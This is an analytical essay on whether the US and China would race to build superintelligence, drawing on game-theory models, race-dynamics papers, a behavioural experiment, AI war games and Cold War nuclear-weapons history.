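A leader's best choice may depend on what the rival does, and the rival has the same problem. Game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, can show which beliefs would lead officials in Washington or Beijing to build superintelligence and which would lead them to hold back, but it can't show what those officials actually believe. War games and experiments give some idea of how people behave when facing similar choices.

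### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

People who expect a race often call it a prisoner's dilemma. In the standard story, police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Betrayal earns a shorter sentence whatever the other suspect does, so both betray, even though both would get shorter sentences if they stayed silent. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, devised the game in 1950.

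In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, and either can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases rabbits goes hungry. Each hunter does best by copying the other, but both would rather share the stag than catch rabbits.

Promises are more useful in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. In the dilemma, each suspect gains by breaking a promise to stay silent, so the promise is useless unless somebody punishes cheats. Two hunters who promise to go after the stag have no reason to break their word unless they doubt each other.

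### How beliefs decide which game it is

Suppose two states each choose whether to build superintelligence or hold back. Each values building it first and keeping it under control at 1, a world in which neither builds it at 0.8, and a disaster at 0. Each values the rival building it first and keeping it under control at *v*, which is lower the more a state expects the winner to dominate it. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first.

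Suppose *v* is 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 15% if one state builds and 30% if both do, because a race leaves less time for safety work. A state that builds alone has an 85% chance of getting 1, which is worth 0.85. Its rival has an 85% chance of getting 0.2, which is worth 0.17. If both build, they have a 70% chance of avoiding disaster, and each is then equally likely to get 1 or 0.2. That averages 0.6, so building is worth 0.42 to each.

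Building is better whatever the rival does. It brings 0.85 instead of 0.8 if the rival holds back, and 0.42 instead of 0.17 if the rival builds. Both states therefore build, and each gets about half of what it would have had if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but different beliefs turn it into other games:

| Risk with one builder | Risk with two | *v* | Only this state builds | Only the rival builds | Both build | Game |
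|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 30% | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.42 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30% | 50% | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.30 | Stag hunt |
| 30% | 50% | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.45 | Holding back is always best |
| 15% | 30% | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.63 | Chicken |

With risks of 30% and 50%, a state no longer wants to build alone, because 0.70 is less than 0.8. It would still build if its rival did, because 0.30 is more than 0.14, so this is a stag hunt. If *v* rises to 0.8, the state should hold back even if its rival builds. Building too would give it a chance of winning, but winning would be only slightly better than losing, and a second project would make disaster more likely. When the risk is low and losing is tolerable, each state wants to build only if the other does not. This game is called chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the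 other will swerve.

In the stag hunt, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 62% likely to do the same. A state that puts the chance at 50% should build superintelligent AI, even though it would prefer that neither did.

The two states may also disagree about the risks, and one optimistic government is enough to start a race. If American leaders had the beliefs in the table's top row, they would build superintelligent AI regardless of what China did. Chinese leaders who believed they were in a stag hunt would then build it too, although they would have held back if the Americans had.

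The same arithmetic applies to a government that lets its companies build superintelligence rather than building it itself, but holding back would then mean stopping those companies, which could reduce growth and tax revenue. If that lowered the value of mutual restraint from 0.8 to 0.6, building alone at a 30% risk, which is worth 0.70, would again be more attractive. The stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma even though neither state feared the other more or disaster less.

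### How likely disaster has to be

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, calculates how likely disaster has to be before an agreement to hold back could last. The threshold is 50% if disaster would be as bad as winning would be good, compared with the present. It falls to 10% if disaster would be nine times as bad, and to 1% if it would be 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, so by their own estimates an agreement with China should be possible. But presidents would negotiate the agreement, and they may not share those estimates.

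The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival, because it depends on whether a state would build while its rival held back, and in that case the state cannot lose the race. This weakens a common argument for racing, that a Chinese victory would be too terrible to risk. But fear of losing still makes an agreement more fragile. In the worked example, the game is still a stag hunt when *v* falls from 0.2 to 0, but each state then has to be 71% sure that the other will hold back, instead of 62%.

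The author thinks nuclear weapons created both games. Building them was a prisoner's dilemma, since each side wanted them whatever the other did. Using them is a stag hunt, because neither side wants a nuclear war, but each would rather strike first if it thought the other was about to.

In the post's main model, only the winner's AI matters, so a second builder adds no danger. A state whose rival has started building therefore always does better by building too, unless disaster is certain. In the worked example, a second builder does add danger, and only for that reason does a state do better by staying out when *v* is 0.8. So a government deciding how to respond to a rival's project needs to know how much danger its own project would add, as well as how dangerous superintelligence is.

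### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models two countries choosing between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating by giving less attention to risk. It assumes that exactly one of them will develop AGI, so neither can prevent it, only affect how fast and how safely it arrives.

Suppose finishing first is worth 100 and finishing second 20. If both countries go at the same pace, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 60. A country that accelerates alone has, say, a 75% chance of winning and can expect 80. But if one or both accelerate, both countries' payoffs fall by the same amount, which represents dangers such as war or losing control of the AI. If that reduction is 10, accelerating alone is worth 70, which is more than 60, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma.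 If it is 30, accelerating alone is worth only 50, and they are in a stag hunt.

In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*, where *A* and *B* are the values of finishing first and second, *c* is the shared cost, and *x* is the chance that a country going at the normal pace beats one that accelerates. The left-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before subtracting the cost.

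Both countries could accelerate however great the shared danger, because the danger is the same whether one accelerates or both do. Once its rival has accelerated, a country faces that danger anyway and may as well improve its chances of winning by accelerating too. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result could change if a second accelerating country added to the danger. They also assume that both governments see the same risks and benefits, although American and Chinese leaders may not.

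Countries can revise their plans as AI improves, so the paper also models a game in which they choose again each round until AGI arrives. Each can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. With the same numbers and a shared cost of 10, a country that keeps cooperating can expect 60. A country that cheats can expect 70 if AGI arrives that round and 50 if it does not, because its rival then retaliates. Cheating therefore yields 52 on average when AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, so the threat works, but 66 when the chance is 80%, so the threat fails.

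An agreement is therefore easiest to keep while AGI seems distant, which is also when leaders have the least reason to seek one. These figures leave out what countries earn from AI before AGI arrives. If steady development earns them more than a crash programme during that time, cooperation can last longer. The threat also works only if each country can detect cheating by the other.

Repeated choices look less helpful in a later RAND model, from Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In this model, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other. "Wonder weapons", repeated choices and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike each make the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI and loss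 of control. In both RAND papers, fear of a shared catastrophe makes cooperation more likely.

In *The Suicide Region*, Tan tries to explain why the United States and China are investing faster in AI even though they acknowledge that it could fail catastrophically. The usual economic advice is to wait, but in Tan's model a country that waits can lose the prize to the other. This might explain why a government would race, but it does not show that governments are racing. Companies make most of the investment in the United States, and they may be trying to pre-empt each other.

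### Racing to the precipice

Rival developers also have to decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first.

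The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. For example, a team with a capability of 1.5 and a safety level of 0.8 scores 0.7. It loses to a team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.3, which scores 0.9. The winner's AI then has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

If *μ* is high, differences in capability usually decide who wins, so a team gains little by cutting precautions. If *μ* is close to zero, the teams are almost equally capable and can get ahead only by taking risks, so they abandon nearly all precautions.

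Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that team. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team that cuts its precautions is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

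They compare three situations: teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everybody's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when *μ* is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everybody's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
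| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never makes the teams safer, and more teams usually make disaster more likely. Surprisingly, disaster also usually becomes more likely when teams know more about capabilities. Two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability choose complete safety, because cutting precautions would improve their chances too little to justify the risk. A team that discovers it is weak has more reason to take that risk. With two teams and an enmity of 1, a team that knows its own capability is only 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.25.

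When all teams know each other's capabilities, a close race is the most dangerous. Suppose the leader is only 0.1 ahead of a team that considers the leader's victory as bad as a disaster. If the leader's safety level were 0.3, the other team could overtake it by choosing a level just below 0.2, and would rather take that chance than lose. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its safety level to 0.1, which leaves a 90% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it could be completely safe.

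There are exceptions. When *μ* is 4, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is slightly lower with five teams (4.0%) than with two (4.7%). Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. When *μ* and enmity are both low, making every team's capability public can also be safer than letting each team know only its own.

The finding about information is consistent with the stag hunt, in which states need to know more about each other in order to cooperate, because the two involve different kinds of information. If an inspector confirms that China has not started a project, the United States has a reason to hold back too, whereas a spy's report that China is two months behind gives it a reason to cut corners. Abraham and colleagues cite a 2024 model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager in which changing what rivals know can promote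 cooperation, so greater secrecy is not always safer.

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* have no option to stop, so the paper cannot show whether states would build superintelligence. It is more useful for estimating the danger of a race that has already begun. Enmity makes losing to the rival look worse, which gives leaders a reason to build, but it also makes disaster more likely, which gives both states a reason to hold back. A leader who notices only the first effect will overrate racing.

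In a model of competing companies, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that splitting the same resources among more competitors makes AGI more dangerous, because each puts more into speed and less into safety. In some circumstances, merging companies or adding a cautious public project makes people better off. A government could therefore have a reason to build AGI even without a foreign rival, but only if its project was more careful than the companies' projects.

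### An experiment with paired players

Real people may not make the choices a model predicts. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play rival technology companies in pairs, to see how they behave in a race. The main analysis covers 338 players.

In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The company that was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, or the two split it if they were level. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. For a player who had always chosen unsafe development, the chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending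 on the version of the game. The chance was lower for players who had chosen unsafe development less often.

After the opening round, players chose unsafe development 58% of the time. The figure was 64% when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. In the two riskier versions, players would have done much better if both had always chosen safe development. Each would earn 59 units in a game of nine rounds, the average length under these rules. If both always chose unsafe development, each could expect 27 units when the maximum risk was 60% and 7 when it was 90%.

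But one unsafe choice was enough to beat a rival who always played safe. In a nine-round game, that choice carried only a 10% risk of a setback, even in the most dangerous version. This may be why raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no noticeable difference. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test two predictions, that this increase would make a difference and that people's general willingness to gamble would predict their choices, but neither held.

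They found other patterns only when they explored the data afterwards, so another experiment is needed to confirm these. The clearest is that players copied each other. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had made one in the previous round. The paper's title refers to a weaker pattern, that players who fell behind took more risks. After rounds in which both players had been safe, this effect was barely statistically significant in one analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead took slightly more risks.

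Players in a stag hunt should copy each other, and copying would help keep a race between states going once it had started. But only a winner could suffer a setback in this experiment, whereas a disaster with superintelligence could kill the losers too. The players also could not negotiate, and they were risking only a few pounds. Officials deciding for a whole country might be more cautious, or more afraid of losing.

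### War games

War games allow negotiation, spying and threats. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise, between September 2020 and July 2024, and describe them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Most games had 8 to 12 players, though some at conferences had 20 to 60. The players formed four teams, usually the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies.

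Each turn represented about two years. Teams could take two policy actions, such as passing a law or launching a cyberattack, and chose what AI research to do. They could keep some of this secret. A facilitator decided what happened next, often by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game was "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

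Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly describe how often things happened in words instead of numbers:

| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| Governments raced through companies by funding them, buying from them or forming partnerships with them | Most games |
| Governments raced each other directly, often after taking over companies | A large minority of games |
| Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the AI jointly | Few games |
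| A team secretly broke such an agreement | Usually, when there was one |
| The side that was behind attacked to stop the leader | "Quite a few games" |
| A team about to deploy the AI delayed because of safety concerns | Never |

Facilitators explicitly offered the last of these choices in almost every game. Some teams paused before reaching the most advanced AI, and those games often ended better.

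Direct races between governments fit the claim that states will build superintelligence themselves. More commonly, governments supported companies without taking them over, which falls between building superintelligence and permitting it. American companies that partnered with their government often kept the final decision about deployment. Chinese companies usually worked so closely with their government that the two acted as one team.

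The attacks by the side that was behind support Katzke and Futerman's warning that a race could lead to war before anybody wins. In a few games, players used nuclear weapons. Agreements that guaranteed each state's independence, whoever built the AI first, made attacks less likely. In the worked example, such a guarantee raises *v*, because a state fears losing less if it expects to survive.

These results are weak evidence about what governments would do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on the memories of three facilitators, who had also helped to design the game and write the paper. Facilitators had filled in a form to record what happened after only 17 of the 43 games. The players were mostly young, educated people from Europe and North America, many of them interested in AI risk, so few can have known from experience how Chinese leaders think. They portrayed China as at least as careful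 about safety as the United States, but this is only evidence of what the players thought of China.

The rules also encouraged some of the results. The designers made AI advance faster than they expected in reality, and they let companies race ahead unless governments intervened. Teams had their own conditions for winning, which gave them a reason to compete. Most importantly, players could see from the rules that radically transformative AI was possible, so the game cannot test the objection that real leaders would dismiss such AI as science fiction.

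In RAND exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, even though this would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. The theory predicts this, but people who already favoured an aggressive policy may also have been more willing to believe in the advantage.

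## Arms races driven by fear of a rival

Unlike players in a war game, who know that nobody will die, American leaders faced real decisions between 1942 and 1961 about whether to build the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and long-range nuclear missiles. Each time, fear of a rival was among the main reasons for going ahead. How far these cases support the rivalry argument depends on whether the rival's programme was real, whether the people deciding knew the danger, and whether the weapon would have been built without the rivalry.

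### The race against Germany

The scientists who first pressed the American and British governments to work on an atomic bomb feared that Germany would get one. Alex Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, traces how that fear rose and fell. It peaked in mid-1942, just as the Americans moved from asking whether a bomb was possible to trying to build one. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before American bombs were due.

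Compton had no intelligence about German work. He assumed that German physicists were as clever and well informed as his own colleagues, and he was right about what they knew. But at about the time he wrote, Germany decided not to make a bomb a priority. The Germans thought it would take an immense effort that they could not manage during the war, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. The United States was racing to produce a bomb before Germany did, but Germany had no programme to produce one, and its scientists were only continuing a small project to build a reactor.

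Germany's decision is a problem for the rivalry argument. Germany had excellent physicists, knew that a bomb might be possible and was at war with countries that were working on one, but it held back because it thought no one could finish one in time. Fear of a rival pushes a state to build only if its leaders think the rival can succeed.

By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that Germany's atomic bomb project was making no progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he agreed a German atomic weapon was unlikely but could not accept this as final, since his spies might have missed a bomb project. In February Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was telling some of them that it *had been* in one. In November a scientific mission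 that followed Allied troops into Europe reported that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to have one in a reasonable time. Even so, Groves does not seem to have been entirely sure until the following spring.

The project went on regardless, because its purpose had changed. Wellerstein describes a gradual shift from a bomb that would deter Germany to a bomb for use against Japan, which had no bomb. Some of the project's scientists, such as Leo Szilard, supported the bomb early on and opposed it later. Wellerstein thinks people who see this as a change of heart overlook how the project's purpose had shifted.

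According to Wellerstein, the only scientist to leave Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, because the race was over was Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, he explains that he had joined to stop Hitler from using an atomic bomb, so he had no reason to stay once Germany had given up on building one. He had already been shocked that March, when Groves remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. Rotblat wrote this down decades later and did not claim to remember the exact words.

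Rotblat also recorded why others stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples about building the bomb and were content to let others decide how to use it.

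Without fear of Germany, the United States might well have spent its wartime money on something else, and the bomb would have come later. It would probably still have come, because physicists realised soon after the discovery of fission in 1938 that a bomb was possible in theory, and the Soviet Union would have been a rival even if Germany had not. But fear of Germany better explains why the project started than why it was finished. Similarly, if the United States began a crash programme to build superintelligence because it feared China, it might not stop if it learned that China was less of a threat than it had thought.

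### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Some of the project's physicists worried that an atomic explosion might destroy the world at once. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* describes how Edward Teller raised this possibility with Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos. A bomb would make the air around it so hot that nitrogen nuclei might collide hard enough to fuse. The energy released would heat more air and cause more fusion, and the reaction might spread around the planet.

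The fire could spread only if burning air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation. Teller and his colleagues Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up a full calculation in 1946, the year after the first test. They found that losses would exceed gains even if nitrogen fused much more easily than anybody expected. But they concluded that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and that more work was "highly desirable". Physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory did that work in 1979 and ruled the danger out. Igniting even the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and seawater with 20 times its actual share of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily.

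According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, when Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, heard about the problem, they decided that the German threat left them no option but to press on while trying to work out the risk. Compton's limit of three chances in a million, which Katzke and Futerman contrast with the risks officials might run with AI, comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, and Compton may have remembered his thinking as tidier than it was. He also never had to choose between his limit and the bomb, because the physicists concluded that the risk was within the limit.

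The physicists knew about this danger, but the politicians may not have. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, writes in *The Doomsday Machine* that there is no evidence that the scientists ever raised it with civilian leaders. If he is right, a few physicists decided for everyone what chance of ending the world was acceptable.

### The hydrogen bomb

In the autumn of 1945 President Truman told Oppenheimer that the Soviets would never build an atomic bomb, according to *Black holes were born* (2023). They tested one in August 1949. The US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, responded by reviewing its whole programme. A memorandum to the president in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* raised the new question of whether to develop a "Super" bomb that could obliterate 100 square miles or more.

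The Super, now known as the hydrogen bomb, would use an atomic bomb to set off fusion in deuterium. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more of it would make a bigger explosion, so the only limit on the bomb's power was what a plane or ship could carry.

The commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought the effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years, but all eight members present advised against it. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, said the bomb should never be produced. They argued that it could only be used to slaughter civilians and that the danger to humanity "wholly outweigh[ed]" any military advantage. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light",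 but wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in renouncing the bomb. They thought such a pledge could work without inspectors, because other countries would probably detect any test.

The committee also answered the argument from rivalry. The six accepted that the Soviets might build the bomb anyway, but thought an American project would not deter them from trying. They argued that if the Soviets ever used one, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. In the same report, the committee still urged the commission to look into producing more material for atomic bombs and to speed up work on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

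Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb in January 1950 because he felt that if the Soviets could develop one, the Americans had to as well. Teller had been making a similar case since 1945, when he wrote to Fermi that if the bomb was possible, they could only delay it by some years. Events had also made the Soviet Union look more threatening. Herbert York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* describes how, in under two years, Communists had taken power in Czechoslovakia, the Soviets had blockaded Berlin, and Mao Zedong's forces had won in China. The committee had a good answer to the fear that the Soviets would use a hydrogen bomb, but a much weaker one to the fear that they would frighten America's allies by being the only country with one.

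This time the rival's programme was real. Soviet physicists were working on fusion weapons before Truman made his decision, and Andrei Sakharov, who became their best-known designer, joined them in 1948. The United States exploded a ten-megaton device in November 1952. The Soviets tested a much smaller bomb that got part of its power from fusion in August 1953, and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

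York, the first director of the Livermore laboratory, concludes that the committee Truman overruled was basically correct. The dates give him some support. The American effort took 33 months from Truman's order to the first test. If the United States had waited for the Soviet test of August 1953 and then worked at the same pace, it would have had a hydrogen bomb in May 1956, about six months after the Soviets. In the meantime it would have had far more atomic bombs than they did. But nobody in 1950 knew how fast the Soviets would go, and a president who guessed wrong might have faced a longer gap.

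American restraint would probably not have stopped Stalin from pursuing the hydrogen bomb. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that the Soviet leadership would have taken such restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. The United States never made the offer that Fermi and Rabi suggested, so nobody can be certain.

The hydrogen bomb is the strongest of these cases against the view that leaders will hold back if they understand a catastrophic danger. Truman's experts had told the government in writing that the bomb's very existence was a danger to humanity as a whole. He had it built anyway because he thought a Soviet monopoly would be worse.

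### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. It launched the first satellite, Sputnik, a few weeks later. American officials judged in a secret estimate that December that the Soviet missile tests had "an extremely high priority" and might be on a "crash" basis. A history released by the CIA (1975) treats that estimate as the start of the missile gap controversy, the dispute over whether the Soviets were far ahead.

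Howard Stoertz of the CIA, in a 1968 paper for the agency's director, set out how the official forecasts changed:

| Date of estimate | Date it applied to | Soviet ICBMs or launchers ready for use |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | mid-1960 to mid-1961 | 500 |
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140 to 200 |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10 to 25 |

Even the last figure was somewhat too high. The Soviets had deployed only two ICBMs by the end of 1960, according to Greg Thielmann in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. He attributes the forecast of 500 to the Air Force and says the CIA expected 100 by 1960. On either account there was no missile gap, because the United States never had fewer ICBMs in place than the Soviet Union.

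The Soviet programme was real but small. Stoertz reports that American analysts eventually concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs while they worked on better ones. The Americans could watch test flights, but they could not see into factories or monitor most of the country. Like Groves in 1944, they reasoned that a lack of evidence did not prove there was nothing to find. They also estimated how many missiles the Soviets could build, and the public compared that number with how many the United States planned to build. Thielmann notes that the Pentagon did not begin to estimate what the Soviets would *probably* do until January 1960.

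British analysts saw much the same raw intelligence but forecast Soviet ICBMs more accurately because they started from different assumptions, so poor information does not explain the whole error.

Several groups gained from the mistake. The Air Force, which would operate America's ICBMs, had a stronger case for buying more of them. Democrats could accuse President Eisenhower's Republican administration of letting the country fall behind. John F. Kennedy, their candidate in 1960, said a month before the election that the Soviets would be ahead in "those very decisive weapons of war". Thielmann adds that the government often asks companies to assess foreign weapons that the same companies could win contracts to counter.

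The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gained too. He boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than what Americans believed. The bluff may have hurt him later, since it strengthened the case for a larger American force.

Kennedy may have believed what he said. Dwayne Day notes in *Of myths and missiles* that only a satellite mission in late 1961 definitively proved that ICBMs were not hidden across Siberia. Stoertz thinks the secret forecasts contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. Sputnik had also frightened people who never saw an intelligence estimate.

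Work on the first American ICBM started years before Sputnik, so the false forecasts of a missile gap did not create it. It entered service in September 1959, four months before its Soviet counterpart. Both countries wanted such missiles because they were rivals, regardless of what the other had already built. The forecasts could only have affected how many the United States wanted and how quickly. It had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967, long after its leaders learned that the gap did not exist.

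### Fear or self-interest

Historians and political scientists explain these races in two main ways. One is the security dilemma, in which both governments arm out of honest fear. The other is that military services, contractors, laboratories and politicians within each country exaggerate the threat because they benefit from new weapons. A book from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) opens with a quotation that combines the two explanations. According to the quotation, "nightmares of inferiority" drove both governments in the Cold War, and the military's political influence made them worse.

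A government that arms purely out of fear should slow down when it learns that its rival is weaker than it thought, whereas a military service that wants missiles will look for another reason to buy them. Self-interest therefore explains a good deal, since the Manhattan Project continued after the German threat had ended and the missile build-up continued after the missile gap had proved false. But fear remained in both cases, because the United States was still at war with Japan in 1945, and in 1961 American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have better missiles from the following year.

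The dissents in the missile estimates are better evidence of self-interest. Stoertz says that the intelligence agencies shared all their evidence, yet the Air Force often put the number of Soviet launchers above the official estimate while the Army often put it below. The Army had no ICBMs and competed with the Air Force for money. Officers in both services could have been sincere and still have read the evidence in the way that suited their service.

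Self-interest explains the hydrogen bomb less well. Several members of the committee that opposed it had helped to build the atomic bomb, and they could have expected money and prestige from a second such project. Other scientists, including Teller and the physicist Ernest Lawrence, did lobby for it, and in 1952 these two also got a second weapons laboratory at Livermore. Self-interest helps to explain who made the case to Truman, but he might not have listened if the Soviets had not just tested an atomic bomb.

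The two motives often cannot be separated, even in one person. Wellerstein thinks Compton genuinely feared a German bomb in 1942, and that this fear was also useful to him because he wanted the American programme to go faster.

Rendall and colleagues liken the technology industry's lobbying over China to past cases in which groups that had privileged information, and something to gain from confrontation, exaggerated foreign threats. AI companies resemble the Air Force of 1957 in that they know more than almost anyone about the technology and would profit from a race. The missile gap suggests that a government relying on such advice could badly overestimate its rival even if nobody lies. It also suggests that better information may come too late to stop a race that the mistake has started.

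### Why states kept the bomb

Fear of a rival may explain why states build a dangerous weapon, but they also have to decide every year whether to keep it. Matthew Rendall examines that decision in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*. In a forum post summarising his argument, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, he gives two reasons why states still have nuclear weapons.

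One is that people disagreed about the danger when it was easiest to act. Leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy or even a world government. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the threat, states had built their armed forces, alliances and defence plans around the bomb, which made it difficult to get rid of. This is the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easy to control before its effects are clear but hard to control afterwards.

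The other reason is that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer but the next one far worse. Suppose nuclear deterrence has a 1% chance of failing each year. A president who serves four years runs a risk of about 4%, and might accept that in exchange for a lower risk of conventional war. Over a century, the risk is about 63%. Each generation gets most of the benefit and leaves most of the danger to later ones, so each has a reason to keep relying on nuclear deterrence.

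Rendall does not think voters reason so coldly. Surveys suggest that many Americans and Russians think a nuclear war would have a sizeable chance of killing them, but few name it among their country's biggest problems. They see it as a problem for the distant future that they can do nothing about, whereas unemployment and inflation are problems now.

He says that deterrence is bound to fail eventually, which is true if the yearly risk never falls far. If that risk started at 1% and halved every ten years, the total risk of failure would never rise above about 18%, however long states kept their weapons. Few people would be comfortable with that risk, but the case against keeping nuclear weapons still depends partly on whether states can make deterrence safer over time.

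Rendall says only that this pattern may "possibly" hold for AI. Many people see superintelligence as a one-time danger, unlike nuclear deterrence, which stays dangerous for as long as it lasts. He replies that getting AI to pursue the right goals may be long and messy, more like curing all disease than curing polio, and that success might not last. He borrows an analogy from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent critics of superintelligence research, in which companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings them five times as much money, but the top one explodes and kills everybody, and nobody knows which rung that is. A company that cares mostly about the near future will always be tempted to climb one more.

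This argument better supports the claim that states would permit superintelligence than the claim that they would build it. A government could end up with superintelligence without ever deciding to have it, if it let companies take each step because that step looked fairly safe. Foreign rivalry would make the next step more tempting, but Rendall's reasoning doesn't depend on it. Stopping may already be costly because economic growth and share prices now depend on AI, while experts still disagree about the danger.

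### What does not carry over

Truman's decision shows that a leader will accept a terrible weapon to avoid a rival's monopoly, but not that a leader will accept a machine that people may be unable to control. Truman's advisers called the bomb a danger to all humanity, but he could order it because he expected Americans to decide whether to use it. The danger came from what people might do with the bomb, and he could hope to manage that through deterrence and careful command. A superintelligence that its makers could not control might harm them as soon as it worked, even if no enemy reacted and no president ordered its use.

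The fear of igniting the atmosphere is a closer parallel, because there too the builders could have destroyed themselves by succeeding. Compton's reported limit suggests that people may be much more careful about such a danger, even in a war against Hitler. But this is a single case, and the physicists could settle the question because they understood collisions between nuclei well enough to calculate what would happen. Nobody can calculate the goals of a machine that does not yet exist, so officials remain free to pick the estimate they like.

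Governments also paid for these weapons, owned them and decided whether to have them. Private firms built missiles, but on government contracts. The General Advisory Committee wrote that the hydrogen bomb had no known or foreseeable use outside war, so no company would have developed one to sell to the public. If Truman had refused to pay for it, the United States would not have had one. A president could not stop superintelligence just by refusing to pay for it, because companies are already funding the work. The nuclear cases are therefore evidence about whether rivalry makes states build weapons, but they provide almost no evidence about whether rivalry stops states from restraining companies.

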